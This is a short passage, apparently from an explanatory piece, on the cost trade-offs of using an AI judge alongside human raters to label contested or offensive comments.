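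The saving could be larger with a more capable judge, but a model that is better at mathematics or coding isn't necessarily better at predicting what offends people. Human labels also cost more on contested content, because one person's judgment isn't enough to represent a divided public. If an auditor wants ten people to judge each of 1,000 comments, halving the number of comments still leaves 5,000 human judgments to collect.
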